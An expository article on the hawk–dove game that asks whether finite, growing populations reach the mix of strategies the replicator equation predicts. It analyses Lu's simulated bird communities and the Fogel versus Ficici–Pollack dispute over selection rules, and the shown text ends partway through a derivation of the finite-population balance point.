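# Do finite, growing populations reach the mix of strategies that the replicator equation predicts?

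## The hawk–dove game and the mix it predicts

The hawk–dove game is a mathematical model of a contest between two individuals over something both want, such as food or territory. It belongs to evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on how common the others are. John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed the game in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species so often settle disputes by threat and retreat, even though an all-out fight might have won the prize. Social scientists study the same game under the names chicken and snowdrift.

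The hawk–dove game's best-known result is that a population containing both aggressive and peaceable individuals should settle at a fixed ratio of the two, whatever ratio it started from. This prediction comes from the replicator equation, which describes a population of unlimited size. A flock of birds or a simulated population is finite and often changes in size, so we can't tell from the equation alone whether it will reach the predicted ratio.

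### Payoffs and the point of balance

Two individuals meet over a resource worth $V$. A hawk attacks, and keeps fighting until it suffers an injury or its opponent gives way. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk therefore takes everything. Two doves share the resource. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning $V$ or of suffering an injury that costs $C$, which comes to $(V-C)/2$ on average. The payoffs to the individual named at the left are:

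| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| dove | $0$ | $V/2$ |

In biology these numbers stand for changes in fitness, roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the analysis needs $V < C$. If an injury lowers fitness by less than the resource raises it, attacking is the better strategy against any opponent, and doves cannot persist.

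Let $x$ be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A hawk earns $x(V-C)/2 + (1-x)V$ on average, and a dove earns $(1-x)V/2$, so a hawk earns $(V - Cx)/2$ more than a dove. This difference is positive when $x$ is below $V/C$, negative when $x$ is above it, and zero at $x = V/C$, which is the mix the replicator equation predicts.

Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses $V = 2$ and $C = 10$, which puts the balance at 20% hawks and 80% doves. A hawk earns −4 against another hawk and 2 against a dove, so at 20% hawks its average is 0.8, the same as a dove's. Hawks average more than doves when they make up 10% of the population (1.4 against 0.9) and less when they make up 50% (−1 against 0.5). A population of doves alone would average 1, more than at the balance, but a lone hawk among them would earn 2, and its offspring would spread.

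### From growing numbers to changing shares

Equal payoffs at 20% do not by themselves show that a population would move there. That takes a rule of change, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied in 1978. The derivation starts from numbers of individuals. Suppose type $i$ has $n_i$ members and grows at a rate equal to its payoff $f_i$, so that $\dot n_i = n_i f_i$, where the dot means change per unit of time. The whole population, $N$, then grows at the average payoff $\bar f$. The share of type $i$ is $x_i = n_i/N$, and the quotient rule of calculus gives

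$$\dot x_i = \frac{\dot n_i}{N} - \frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{\dot N}{N} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Wesson and Rand (2013), in *Alternate Models of Replicator Dynamics*, also start from exponential growth but interpret the average term as a correction that holds the total population constant. Both interpretations lead to the same equation for the shares.

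$N$ drops out of the equation for $x$ because the payoffs depend only on the shares. If one in five animals is a hawk, a hawk's expected payoff from random meetings is the same in a population of a hundred as in a population of a billion. Adding a constant to both growth rates raises the average by the same amount, so the difference between each rate and the average is unchanged, and $x$ follows the same path even if the constant turns a shrinking population into a growing one. With $V = 2$, $C = 10$ and payoffs read directly as growth rates, a population that starts with 99% hawks shrinks to less than 3% of its original size before the share of doves is high enough for growth to resume, but the equation for $x$ does not include this change in size.

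Crowding does not necessarily change this. Ecologists describe competing species with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each species' growth slows as the others become numerous. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show that when all types have the same basic growth rate, their shares follow the same path as under the replicator equation, at a pace that depends on how crowded the population is. When basic growth rates differ, this equivalence no longer holds, and the shares can behave in more complex ways.

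The replicator equation also describes learning in a population without births or deaths. Suppose each player occasionally compares its payoff with that of a random other player and, if the other earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Strategies then spread as they would through reproduction. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) notes that this equivalence holds in the limit of infinite population size.

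### Why the starting mix costs only time

Hawk–dove is one case of a wider family. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write the general two-strategy game with four payoffs. Strategy A earns $a$ against A and $b$ against B, while B earns $c$ against A and $d$ against B. If $x$ is the share of A, the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,\big[(a-b-c+d)\,x + b - d\big],$$

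and the bracket vanishes at

$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{a-b-c+d}.$$

For the hawk–dove payoffs, $x^* = V/C$. In a coexistence game ($a < c$ and $b > d$), the rarer strategy earns more, so the population moves toward $x^*$. In a coordination game ($a > c$ and $d > b$), the more common strategy earns more, so $x^*$ is a tipping point and the starting mix determines which strategy wins. In a dominance game, one strategy earns more at every mix and takes over from any starting mix that includes it.

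For hawks and doves the equation rearranges to

$$\dot x = \frac{C}{2}\,x(1-x)\left(\frac{V}{C} - x\right).$$

When both types are present, $x(1-x)$ is positive, so the sign of the last bracket determines whether the share of hawks rises or falls. The share rises when it is below $V/C$ and falls when it is above. Its rate of change shrinks to zero as $x$ approaches $V/C$, so it cannot overshoot, and there is no other resting point along the way. Every population that starts with both strategies therefore moves toward the predicted mix. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* works through a version in which the predicted mix is half hawks and half doves. In one unit of time, the share of doves falls from 0.6 to 0.561 or rises from 0.4 to 0.439, depending on where it starts.

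With $V = 2$ and $C = 10$, a population that begins with one hawk in a thousand needs about 9 units of time to reach 19% hawks, and one that begins with one hawk in a million needs about 16. Making hawks a thousand times rarer at the start adds only about seven units, because a rare type with an advantage multiplies exponentially.

The recovery depends on the fact that, under the replicator equation, no strategy that is present goes extinct in a finite time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. However small the share of hawks becomes, it can grow back. But in a population of 1,000 animals, the share can't fall to one in a million, because a single hawk is already one in a thousand.

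### The version with separate generations

Many organisms, and most simple simulations, advance one generation at a time. The rule is then a multiplication. Give every individual a base fitness $B$, large enough to keep all totals positive, and add its payoff from the game. If $\pi_H$ is the average payoff of a hawk and $\bar\pi$ that of the whole population, the next generation's share of hawks is

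$$x' = x\,\frac{B + \pi_H}{B + \bar\pi}.$$

Suppose $V = 2$, $C = 10$ and $B = 5$, and half the population are hawks. A hawk's fitness is then 4 and a dove's is 5.5, for an average of 4.75, so the next generation has about 42% hawks. The following two generations have about 37% and 33%. A larger $B$ would slow the approach to the predicted mix, because the contest would matter less to total fitness.

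With this rule, the population does not jump past $x^*$ from one generation to the next and swing back and forth. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the map from one generation to the next is smooth and reversible, so with only two strategies it preserves order, and a population below $x^*$ stays below it as it climbs. They find more complicated behaviour only with three or more strategies.

If the change per generation is small, the rule becomes a differential equation that divides the difference in the standard replicator equation, payoff minus average payoff, by average fitness. Sandholm (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls this the Maynard Smith replicator dynamic. In a single population, it differs from the standard equation only in speed, and it runs relatively fast when average payoffs are low.

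### A stable strategy and a stable mix

Maynard Smith derived $V/C$ by asking which strategy could resist invasion once everybody used it, without an equation for how the population changes over time. An evolutionarily stable strategy earns at least as much against itself as any rare mutant strategy earns against it and, if the two tie, earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

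Such a strategy can be a mixed one, meaning that a single individual randomises between behaviours. In the hawk–dove game, take an animal that plays hawk with probability $V/C$ in each contest. Against a population of such animals every strategy earns the same, so the test falls to the tie-break. For a mutant that plays hawk with some other probability $\omega$, the chapter *Replicator Dynamics* works out the resident's advantage as

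$$\frac{C}{2}\left(\frac{V}{C} - \omega\right)^2,$$

which is positive for every $\omega$ other than $V/C$. The mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable.

This number can be either the probability with which every member of a uniform population plays hawk, or the share of lifelong hawks in a population where nobody randomises. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, trace the second reading to Maynard Smith as well. In their example, players using the mixed strategy play dove one time in three, and the corresponding population is one third permanent doves and two thirds permanent hawks. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls such a population an evolutionarily stable state, to distinguish it from the strategy.

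In its usual form, the replicator equation describes individuals that each play one pure strategy, so its stability results apply to the mix of types in the population. Sandholm finds it "curious" that evolutionary stability guarantees stability under this equation, because evolutionary stability is defined for a population whose members all play the same mixed strategy.

### What the equation assumes

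Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) write in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* that the replicator equation is still the most widely used equation in the field, half a century after its introduction. Roca and colleagues list its four assumptions: an infinitely large population, payoffs averaged over the current mix, no mutation, and a rate of change linear in payoff differences. Real and simulated populations violate the first two almost by definition.

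The replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population because shares can change smoothly only if one birth or death has a negligible effect on them. Hofbauer and Sigmund mention an alternative, which is to read each $x_i$ as an expected value over a large collection of separate populations. But a mix in the average doesn't imply that strategies coexist within any one population. If a fifth of the populations consisted entirely of hawks and the rest entirely of doves, the average share of hawks would be 20%, even though no population contained both.

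Average payoffs are a similar idealization. At the predicted mix in the example above, a hawk earns an average of 0.8 per contest, but in any single contest it either gains 2 or loses 10. It gains 2 nine times in ten, by meeting a dove or winning a fight, and loses 10 one time in ten. Over many contests, or across many hawks, the results come close to the average. If an animal reproduces or dies after only two or three contests, its results can be far from the average, and in a small population these chance differences change the shares of hawks and doves.

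Because the population size $N$ cancels, the equation gives the same forecast for a thriving population as for one with four members left. It cannot describe how the mix of strategies determines the number of individuals that survive.

Traulsen and Hauert concede that it is not clear in advance when an infinite population is a good approximation to a finite one. In a finite population, two outcomes become possible that the equation rules out for a mixed start in a coexistence game. One is fixation, in which one strategy has taken over the whole population and the other is gone. Without mutation or newcomers, the lost strategy cannot return, so fixation is an absorbing state, meaning one that a random process cannot leave. Under these conditions, chance eventually brings any population of fixed finite size to fixation, though this may take an enormously long time. The other outcome is collapse,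 in which the whole population dies. A population can reach fixation and then live on indefinitely as all doves, or it can collapse while both strategies are still present, even at a ratio close to $x^*$.

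## A simulated community of 1,000 hawks and doves

In *Computational Validation of a Mathematical Model of Stable Multi-Species Communities*, Lu (2023) simulated isolated communities of hawks and doves, modelled as two species of bird that compete for food. Most of the communities settled at the ratio that game theory predicts, but some lost all their hawks and others died out. Lu wrote the first version of the paper for a game theory course at Northwestern University and later added an analysis of the communities that failed.

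### Survival as the payoff

Every day in Lu's simulation, the birds go out to eat and pair up at random. The payoff from a meeting is the chance of surviving it. Two hawks fight continuously and get no food, so both die. A hawk that meets a dove takes most of the food and is certain to survive, while the dove survives one time in four. Two doves split the food, and each survives eleven times in twelve. For the bird named at the left, the chances of survival are:

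| | meets a hawk | meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | 0 | 1 |
| dove | 1/4 | 11/12 |

This is still a hawk–dove game, because a hawk does better than a dove against a dove and worse against a hawk. It differs from Maynard Smith's version in two ways that affect the results. A fight between hawks kills both, whereas in the original one of them wins the resource. Also, a dove that meets a dove does almost as well as a hawk that meets a dove, so a rare hawk has only a small advantage.

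If $h$ is the share of hawks, a hawk survives the day with probability $1-h$ and a dove with probability $11/12 - 2h/3$. Both probabilities equal $3/4$ when $h = 1/4$, so Lu predicts a community of 25% hawks and 75% doves. Food limits the community to 1,000 birds, and at the predicted mix three-quarters of them survive each day, leaving about 187.5 hawks and 562.5 doves. These numbers only make sense as counts taken after the day's deaths, in a community that breeds back up to 1,000 before the next round of meetings.

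Each run starts with 1,000 birds and lasts 200 days. Between runs, Lu varied the starting share of doves and the maximum growth rate, which is the same for both species.

### Where the runs ended

Lu first ran simulations in sets of 100, with random starting mixes and random growth rates. The vast majority converged to the predicted ratio and stayed near it. Lu doesn't give the exact proportion, which would depend on the range of the random draws.

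The communities could stay near the ratio but not exactly at it, because births and deaths change the counts by whole birds. In a rough calculation that is not in Lu's paper, luck in who meets whom and who survives moves the hawk share by about one percentage point a day (one standard deviation) when 250 of the 1,000 birds are hawks. The game corrects only about a twelfth of any deviation each day, so the standard deviation builds up to about 2.7 points. Zero hawks is more than nine standard deviations from the predicted mix, so 200 days is far too short for chance alone to remove the hawks from a community at that mix.

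Smaller communities fluctuate more. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) simulates hawk–dove populations of 128, 1,024 and 4,096 players under a different rule, in which every player meets every other and a threshold score determines who survives. The standard deviation shrank in proportion to one over the square root of population size, and the simulations needed roughly 10,000 players to come close to the result for an infinite population. If Lu's birds followed the same scaling, the hawk share in a community of 128 would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. Zero hawks would then be little more than three standard deviations below the average, so hawks could realistically die out by chance.

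To find where the prediction fails, Lu varied one quantity at a time. In one set of 100 runs, the growth rate was 0.5 and the starting mix ranged from no doves to all doves. In another set, communities started with 75% doves and the growth rate ranged from 0 to 10. Lu took the average number of each species over the last 100 days as its stable population, and classed a community as failed if either average was below 100. Communities failed when the starting share of doves or the growth rate was very close to zero.

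In most of the failures, almost all the birds died. This happened both when there were few doves at the start and when growth was slow. In the rest, the hawks died out and the doves survived. Lu points out that hawks cannot survive alone at any growth rate, because every meeting would be between two hawks and would kill both.

Lu then tested 2,700 combinations of growth rate (from 0 to 3) and starting share of doves (from 0 to 1), running each 30 times. Mixed communities usually lasted if growth was above a certain level and the starting mix was not extreme. Faster growth could compensate for a smaller starting share of doves, and a larger share for slower growth.

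Lu offers no theory of where the boundary between success and failure lies, and suggests it as a subject for further work. The derivation below, which is not Lu's, gets much of the answer from the payoff table and one assumption about growth.

### The pull toward 25%

Start with the mix of strategies. Out of a community with hawk share $h$, the fraction that survives as hawks is $h(1-h)$, and the fraction of all birds that survives is

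$$s(h) = h(1-h) + (1-h)\left(\frac{11}{12} - \frac{2h}{3}\right) = (1-h)\left(\frac{11}{12} + \frac{h}{3}\right).$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the next day's share of hawks:

$$h' = \frac{h}{\frac{11}{12} + \frac{h}{3}}.$$

This is the rule for separate generations, with survival in place of fitness. Population size drops out of the equation, as it does in the replicator equation. The growth rate also drops out if births multiply both species by the same factor and hunger removes the same fraction of each. For the same reason, the classic hawk–dove payoffs still apply when a population grows exponentially, or when the deaths that limit its growth fall equally on both strategies (*Instant cost and delayed reward*, 2026).

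Lu's description of the food supply leaves some doubt about whether this condition holds. Lu writes that the probability that a species has members without food is proportional to the size of the population. If this means that every bird is equally likely to go hungry, hunger has no effect on the mix. If it means that each bird of the more numerous species is more likely to go hungry, hunger favours hawks, and their share should settle above 25%. The first reading is more plausible because the simulated communities settled at the predicted ratio.

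The rule has an exact solution, which is easiest to see from the reciprocal of $h$:

$$\frac{1}{h'} - 4 = \frac{11}{12}\left(\frac{1}{h} - 4\right).$$

The predicted mix has $1/h = 4$, and each day the difference between $1/h$ and 4 shrinks by a twelfth. When $h$ is close to 25%, the difference between $h$ and 25% shrinks at almost the same rate, so it halves in about 8 days.

At that pace, 200 days is enough from almost any start. If a community begins with one hawk and 999 doves, and the hawk's descendants avoid early bad luck, the hawks' share of the community grows by a factor of 12/11 a day while they are rare. It reaches 24% around day 100, when Lu's averaging period begins. An excess of hawks shrinks much faster. A community that begins with 99% hawks has 79% after one day and less than 50% after five.

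Under this rule, a community that starts with any mix of both species should reach 25% hawks, so the failures must be due to the number of birds.

### How fast a community must grow

Lu posted the simulation's code online, but the paper describes growth only in words: each species grows exponentially at the same maximum rate, limited by a finite daily supply of food. The simplest rule that fits this description multiplies the survivors by $1+r$ each day until the community reaches its ceiling of 1,000. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, follow earlier ecologists in using the same rule for populations threatened with extinction. McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues (2017), in *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size*, use a similar rule.

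A community below its ceiling then changes by a factor of $(1+r)\,s(h)$ each day. At the predicted mix, $s = 3/4$, so the community avoids shrinking only if $(1+r)\cdot\tfrac34 \ge 1$, that is, if $r \ge 1/3$. For doves alone, $s = 11/12$, so $r$ only has to be at least 1/11, or about 9% a day.

The higher threshold fits the failures Lu saw in communities that started with 75% doves. On a scale of growth rates from 0 to 10, 1/3 is very close to zero. In the larger set of runs, a better starting mix can make up for slow growth only when $r$ is above 1/3. Below that, a community with a perfect mix can still shrink, because a quarter of the birds die each day and the survivors don't produce enough young to replace them.

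When $r$ is between 1/11 and 1/3, doves can survive alone but not with their predicted share of hawks. At $r = 0.2$, for example, doves on their own grow by 10% a day until they reach the ceiling, and could stay near it indefinitely. If one hawk joins 1,000 doves, hawks spread because they survive better than doves while they are rare. Around day 65 they pass 13% of the community, and deaths begin to outnumber births. Hawks still survive better than doves, so their share keeps rising toward 25% while the community shrinks, eventually by 10% a day. Before day 150, the calculation gives less than one bird.

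Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) applies the term to a viable population that evolves into one that cannot persist. This can happen when the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is, because the interests of individuals can then diverge from those of the population (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013, *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*). Each hawk gains by being a hawk, and the birds that meet it later bear the losses. The replicator equation would still predict the mix correctly throughout, since the share of hawks keeps approaching 25% as the birds disappear.

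A shrinking community can recover if it loses its hawks in time. Under the payoff table, a hawk always survives a meeting with a dove, so contests kill hawks only in pairs and cannot kill a single remaining hawk. Unless hunger removes them, hawks disappear only if the last ones all meet each other on the same day, which is very unlikely in a large community. But when two hawks and six doves remain, the hawks have a 1/7 chance of meeting on any given day, and both die if they do. At $r = 0.2$, the six doves can then grow back to the ceiling.

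This would produce Lu's second kind of failure, in which only doves remain. McAvoy and colleagues found a similar outcome in a game where cooperators make sacrifices to support everyone. In about 15% of runs that started with five cooperators and five free-riders, the free-riders died out and the population survived. In the rest, the population collapsed. In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations* (Huang, Hauert and Traulsen, 2015), contests also determine population size, and a small population can die out by chance.

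### The crash from 990 hawks

Growth above 1/3 is not enough if a community starts with too many hawks. Suppose $r = 0.5$, the rate Lu used when varying the starting mix, and the community begins with 990 hawks and 10 doves. On the first day, almost every hawk meets another hawk, and both die. Only the ten or so hawks that meet a dove survive. Most of those doves die too, leaving two or three, so about 12 of the 1,000 birds survive the day.

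These 12 birds breed, and about 19 go out to eat on the second morning. Most are still hawks, so only four or five survive. The expected number after the third day is 2.6. The hawk share falls quickly during this time, but with $r = 0.5$ a community grows only when at least two-thirds of its birds survive each day, which requires a hawk share below about 36%. The share doesn't fall that low until day 11, when the expected number of birds is about 0.8 at the end of the day, or 1.2 after breeding.

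The equation then predicts a recovery. The expected population grows a little faster each day, until the rate approaches 12.5%, and is back at its ceiling before day 80. With about 187 hawks and 562 doves, the community would count as a success by Lu's test, which uses only the last 100 days.

A real community of birds cannot shrink to 0.8 of a bird and then recover. *Pools versus Queues* calls fractional individuals biologically meaningless, which it considers harmless in a model of a large population but a serious problem in a model of a small one. Fowler (2021), in *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae*, discusses the best-known case, a rabies model in which the density of infected foxes falls to $10^{-18}$ per square kilometre and the epidemic later returns. Fowler concludes that if a continuous model keeps a population at a very low level for a significant time, the real population will die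 out.

In Lu's game, the expected numbers, read as averages over many runs, give some idea of how often this would happen. At the low point, the 0.8 birds consist of about 0.3 hawks and 0.5 doves. Because doves come in whole numbers, an average of half a dove means that about half the runs or more have no doves left, and the fraction is higher if some runs have several. Once the doves are gone, the remaining hawks kill each other. In about one run in twenty, all ten doves die on the first day.

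So the community probably dies out, though not in every run. This estimate is rough because the equation assumes that a bird's chance of meeting a hawk equals the average share of hawks, and in a group of five birds one lucky meeting changes every bird's chances. In some runs, the hawks should die out while a few doves are still alive. The doves can then recover quickly, since on their own they grow by 37.5% a day at this growth rate, but the run would still fail Lu's test because only one species would be left.

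How much the low point matters can be seen from a formula that Fowler gives for the simplest case, in which individuals give birth at rate $\lambda$ and die at rate $\mu$ independently of each other. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\mu$, a population that starts with $m$ individuals eventually dies out with probability

$$\left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\right)^m.$$

If a quarter of the birds die each day and the survivors multiply by 1.5, $\mu/\lambda$ is about 0.71. A population founded by one bird then dies out about 71% of the time, and one founded by ten birds about 3% of the time. Lu's birds are not independent, but a community whose lowest count is ten or more birds is still much less likely to die out than one that falls to a single bird.

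The low point depends on both quantities that Lu varied. Under the assumed growth rule, the table gives the smallest expected number of birds at the end of any day and the day on which it occurs.

| growth rate $r$ | start: 990 hawks, 10 doves | start: 900 hawks, 100 doves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 (day 11) | 13 (day 11) |
| 1 | 4.1 (day 4) | 58 (day 4) |
| 2 | 9.1 (day 2) | 111 (day 2) |

This reproduces the trade-off in Lu's results. The share of hawks follows the same path at every value of $r$, so faster growth does not improve the mix. It adds more births while that share is falling, so more birds are alive when the danger has passed. A larger starting share of doves helps mainly by making the first day less deadly. At $r = 0.5$, a community that starts with 100 doves falls to a low of 13 birds, which most runs should survive, and one that starts with equal numbers of hawks and doves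 never falls below about 375. Failures at this growth rate should therefore occur only when the starting share of doves is very small, as Lu found.

Orr and Unckless describe the same U-shaped path in populations that face a sudden change in their environment. The common type declines, a rare type that can cope with the change increases, and the total falls and then rises. When the rare type began with only a few copies, the ordinary growth equation poorly estimated the size of the surviving populations, because these were mostly the ones in which the rare type had multiplied faster than expected in the first few generations. By the same reasoning, the communities that survive a start with 990 hawks should mostly be those in which several doves happened to survive the first few days. They would have more than 0.8 birds at their low point and would recover sooner than the equation predicts.

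A shortage of hawks is much less dangerous than a shortage of doves, which can kill every bird in the model. With 10 hawks and 990 doves, about 911 birds survive the first day, and at $r = 0.5$ the community is back at its ceiling by the next morning. The only serious risk is that the ten hawks die out by chance before they become common, leaving a community of doves.

### One payoff table and one starting size

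The simulations show that the mix of hawks and doves still matches the prediction when birds meet at random and come in whole numbers, if growth is fast enough and the starting mix is not extreme. This is narrower than Lu's conclusion that simple game theory models can be powerful predictors of real-world behaviour, because the simulations cover one imaginary community whose rules came from the same payoff table as the prediction.

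The severity of the crashes depends on that table. In *Instant cost and delayed reward*, the winner of a fight between hawks gets the resource and only the loser can die, so a population made up almost entirely of hawks loses at most half its members in a round. A start with 990 hawks and 10 doves would leave at least 510 birds, compared with about 12 under Lu's table. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) uses similar payoffs and finds that the average reward per contest is the same at every mix, because every contest has a winner, so aggression harms the population only through deaths. Lu's hawks kill each other and also destroy the value of the food they fight over, so collapse is probably more common in this community than in most versions of the game.

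The gaps in the description of the food rule matter most when few birds are left. Lu doesn't explain what happens to the bird left without a partner when the number of birds is odd. If it eats alone and survives, a single dove could restart the community. Lu also doesn't explain how the program rounds one and a half birds to a whole number. At $r = 0.5$, rounding down would leave a lone bird alone forever, while rounding up would turn it into two birds within a day. These details would make little difference to a community of 750, but they could move the boundary between success and failure.

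The length of the runs can also cause communities near that boundary to be misclassified. At $r = 0.32$, just under the threshold, a community that starts at the predicted mix shrinks by 1% a day and fails Lu's test. One that starts with a single hawk stays near the ceiling until about day 100, when hawks have become common enough to start the decline. Its averages over the last 100 days would be high enough to pass, even though the community is dying out.

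Lu also kept the ceiling at 1,000 birds in every run. In some models, the ceiling affects which strategy wins. *Sea level rise and the evolution of aggression on islands* combines a hawk–dove contest over territories with a population model of two extinct island birds, the dodo of Mauritius and the solitaire of Rodrigues. Aggression spread through the whole population when the island shrank below a certain size, which could explain why the solitaire evolved aggressive traits and the dodo did not.

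The fixed starting size has a more direct effect on Lu's main result. A 1% share of doves is 10 birds in a community of 1,000 but 1,000 birds in a community of 100,000. If the ceiling is also raised a hundredfold, the low point at $r = 0.5$ rises from 0.8 birds to about 83, enough to make recovery very likely. Lu attributes the failures to extreme imbalances in the starting mix, but the same imbalances would probably do no lasting harm in the larger community.

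## The dispute over simulations with a fixed number of players

In Lu's simulation, a community could lose its hawks or die out, and its size changed from day to day. A program that restores the population to the same size every generation prevents collapse, so it isolates the effect of chance on the mix. Between 1995 and 2007, two groups of researchers ran such programs on the same hawk–dove game and reached opposite conclusions about whether a finite population stays at the predicted mix. Much of the disagreement came from the update rule, the procedure that turns payoffs into the next generation.

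### Populations that left the predicted mix

David Fogel and Gary Fogel began the dispute in 1995 with *Evolutionary stable strategies are not always stable under evolutionary dynamics*. *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies* (Fogel, Fogel and Andrews, 1997) extended the simulations to a variety of conditions. *On the Instability of Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Small Populations* (Gary Fogel and colleagues, 1998) varied the strength of selection and how thoroughly the players mixed. The researchers objected that the theory assumes an unlimited population and payoffs equal to their averages, neither of which is realistic in nature. They started each population exactly at the predicted mix and watched whether it stayed there.

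The payoffs to the player named at the left were:

| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | −25 | 50 |
| dove | 0 | 15 |

These are Maynard Smith's payoffs with $V = 50$ and $C = 100$, except that two doves who meet each lose 10, usually explained as time wasted on display. When a fraction $x$ of the population are hawks, a hawk averages $50 - 75x$ and a dove averages $15(1-x)$. The hawk's advantage is therefore $35 - 60x$, which is zero at $x^* = 7/12$, or about 58.3% hawks.

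*Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies* (Ficici and Pollack, 2000) describes three experiments from the 1995 paper, each run with 60, 600 and 6,000 players. Every player met every other. The program then ranked the players by score and replaced the lower half with copies of the upper half, a rule known as truncation selection.

In one experiment, the payoffs were random. A fight between hawks gave 50 to one and −100 to the other, and a meeting of doves gave 40 to one and −10 to the other, which left the averages unchanged. The populations of 60 and 600 fluctuated erratically or went through short-lived, irregular cycles, while the population of 6,000 ended as all hawks. Another experiment added a slight chance of mutation, in which a hawk's offspring would be a dove or the reverse. The results were much the same, except that mutation kept bringing back the missing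 strategy. In the control experiment, which had fixed payoffs and no mutation, the populations jumped to all hawks immediately.

For some of the 1997 simulations, Fogel and colleagues used a different rule, roulette-wheel selection. The program picks a parent separately for each member of the next generation, and a player's chance of being picked is proportional to its fitness. The results were closer to the theory, but the average share of hawks still differed from 7/12 by more than chance could explain. Fogel and colleagues concluded that evolutionary stability may be a poor guide to finite populations "even when the conditions correspond closely with the infinite population model".

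### Copying the top half

Ficici and Pollack, computer scientists at Brandeis University, replied that truncation selection would have produced the same failure in an infinite population. Suppose hawks make up 55% of the players. This is below 7/12, so with fixed payoffs every hawk outscores every dove. Since hawks are also more than half the players, the top half of the ranking contains only hawks, and the next generation consists entirely of their copies. The same happens from any hawk share between one half and 7/12, in a population of any size.

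When exactly 7/12 of the players are hawks, everyone has the same score, and the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. But if players never meet themselves, hawks in a finite population score slightly higher than doves at 7/12, for a reason explained below. They then take over in one generation, as the control experiment found.

The same reasoning gives the rest of the rule. Below one half, all the hawks are in the top half, so their share doubles. Above 7/12, the doves have the higher score, so their share doubles instead. A population that starts with 33% hawks goes to 66%, 32%, 64%, 28% and 56%, and then to 100%. Some other starting points lead to a cycle, such as 20%, 40%, 80%, 60% and back to 20%, so those populations don't settle at 7/12 either.

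Truncation fails because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Near the balance point, the payoff difference shrinks, and under the replicator equation the change in the mix shrinks with it. But with truncation, a hawk that outscores the doves by a hundredth of a point gains as much as one that outscores them by fifty. Replacing fewer players each generation doesn't solve this. If the program replaces only the worst tenth with copies of the best tenth, a population with 58% hawks alternates between 58% and 68% forever. Ficici and Pollack report that in an infinite population, truncation leads to all hawks, a cycle or chaos, depending on how many players it replaces.

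Random payoffs weaken the rule's effect, because luck puts some members of the weaker strategy in the top half. Ficici and Pollack suspect that the population of 6,000 lost its doves because each player's luck averaged out over so many contests. A rough calculation supports them. At the predicted mix, the standard deviation of a hawk's average score is about 7.4 points in a population of 60 but only about 0.7 in a population of 6,000, so a small difference between the strategies affects the ranking much more in the larger population. The largest population was the one that lost a strategy, whereas it should have stayed closest to the predicted mix if finite size had caused the failure.

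Several common selection rules, including truncation, have this problem. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, tested six alternatives to selection in proportion to fitness. Five never reached a mixed equilibrium, and the sixth, Boltzmann selection, did so only when selection was weak enough.

In a version studied more recently, players survive if their score reaches a fixed threshold. *Worst-case control via linear programming*, a preprint, and its published version, *Linear Programming for Computing Equilibria Under Truncation Selection and Designing Defensive Strategies* (2025), assume a large population in which everyone earns the average payoff for their strategy. A hawk earns −25 against a hawk and 45 against a dove, while a dove earns 5 against a hawk and 15 against a dove, so the predicted mix is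 half hawks and half doves. With a threshold of 0, both strategies survive at any hawk share up to 64%, and the mix stays the same as at the start. At higher shares, all the hawks fall below the threshold at once, and only doves remain.

The formulas in the preprint also imply that a high threshold can kill everyone. At the predicted mix, both strategies earn 10, so a threshold of 12 eliminates the whole population in the first round. If the population starts with 40% hawks, the doves earn 11 and die, while the hawks earn 17 and refill the population. In the next round, the hawks meet only each other, earn −25 and die. Both versions of the paper conclude that populations under this rule do not generally converge to an equilibrium of the underlying game. Because both versions assume a large population, their conclusion supports Ficici and Pollack's view that truncation itself is the problem.

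*Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation* (2016) finds that a threshold does lead to the replicator equation in one case, when luck varies the payoffs equally in every kind of contest. The Fogels' game does not meet this condition, because a fight between hawks moves each score 75 points from its average, while a meeting of doves moves each score only 25. According to *Worst-case control via linear programming*, this difference can help hawks when the threshold is well above the average scores, because survival then requires unusual luck and hawks get more of the unusually lucky scores.

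### The balance point when nobody meets itself

The roulette-wheel results need a different explanation, because this rule does select in proportion to fitness. Ficici and Pollack's first objection was that Fogel and colleagues had compared their averages with the wrong number.

The infinite-population formula assumes that a hawk's opponents include the same share of hawks as the whole population. This is slightly wrong in a finite population where no player meets itself. With 35 hawks and 25 doves, a hawk can meet 34 hawks and 25 doves, while a dove can meet 35 hawks and 24 doves. Both do better against doves, so excluding self-play slightly raises a hawk's average payoff and lowers a dove's.

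To correct for this in a population of $n$, subtract each player's meeting with itself from its average payoff. The hawk's average rises by $25/n$ and the dove's falls by $15/n$, so the hawk's advantage becomes

$$35 - 60x + \frac{40}{n},$$

which is zero at

$$x = \frac{7}{12} + \frac{2}{3n}.$$

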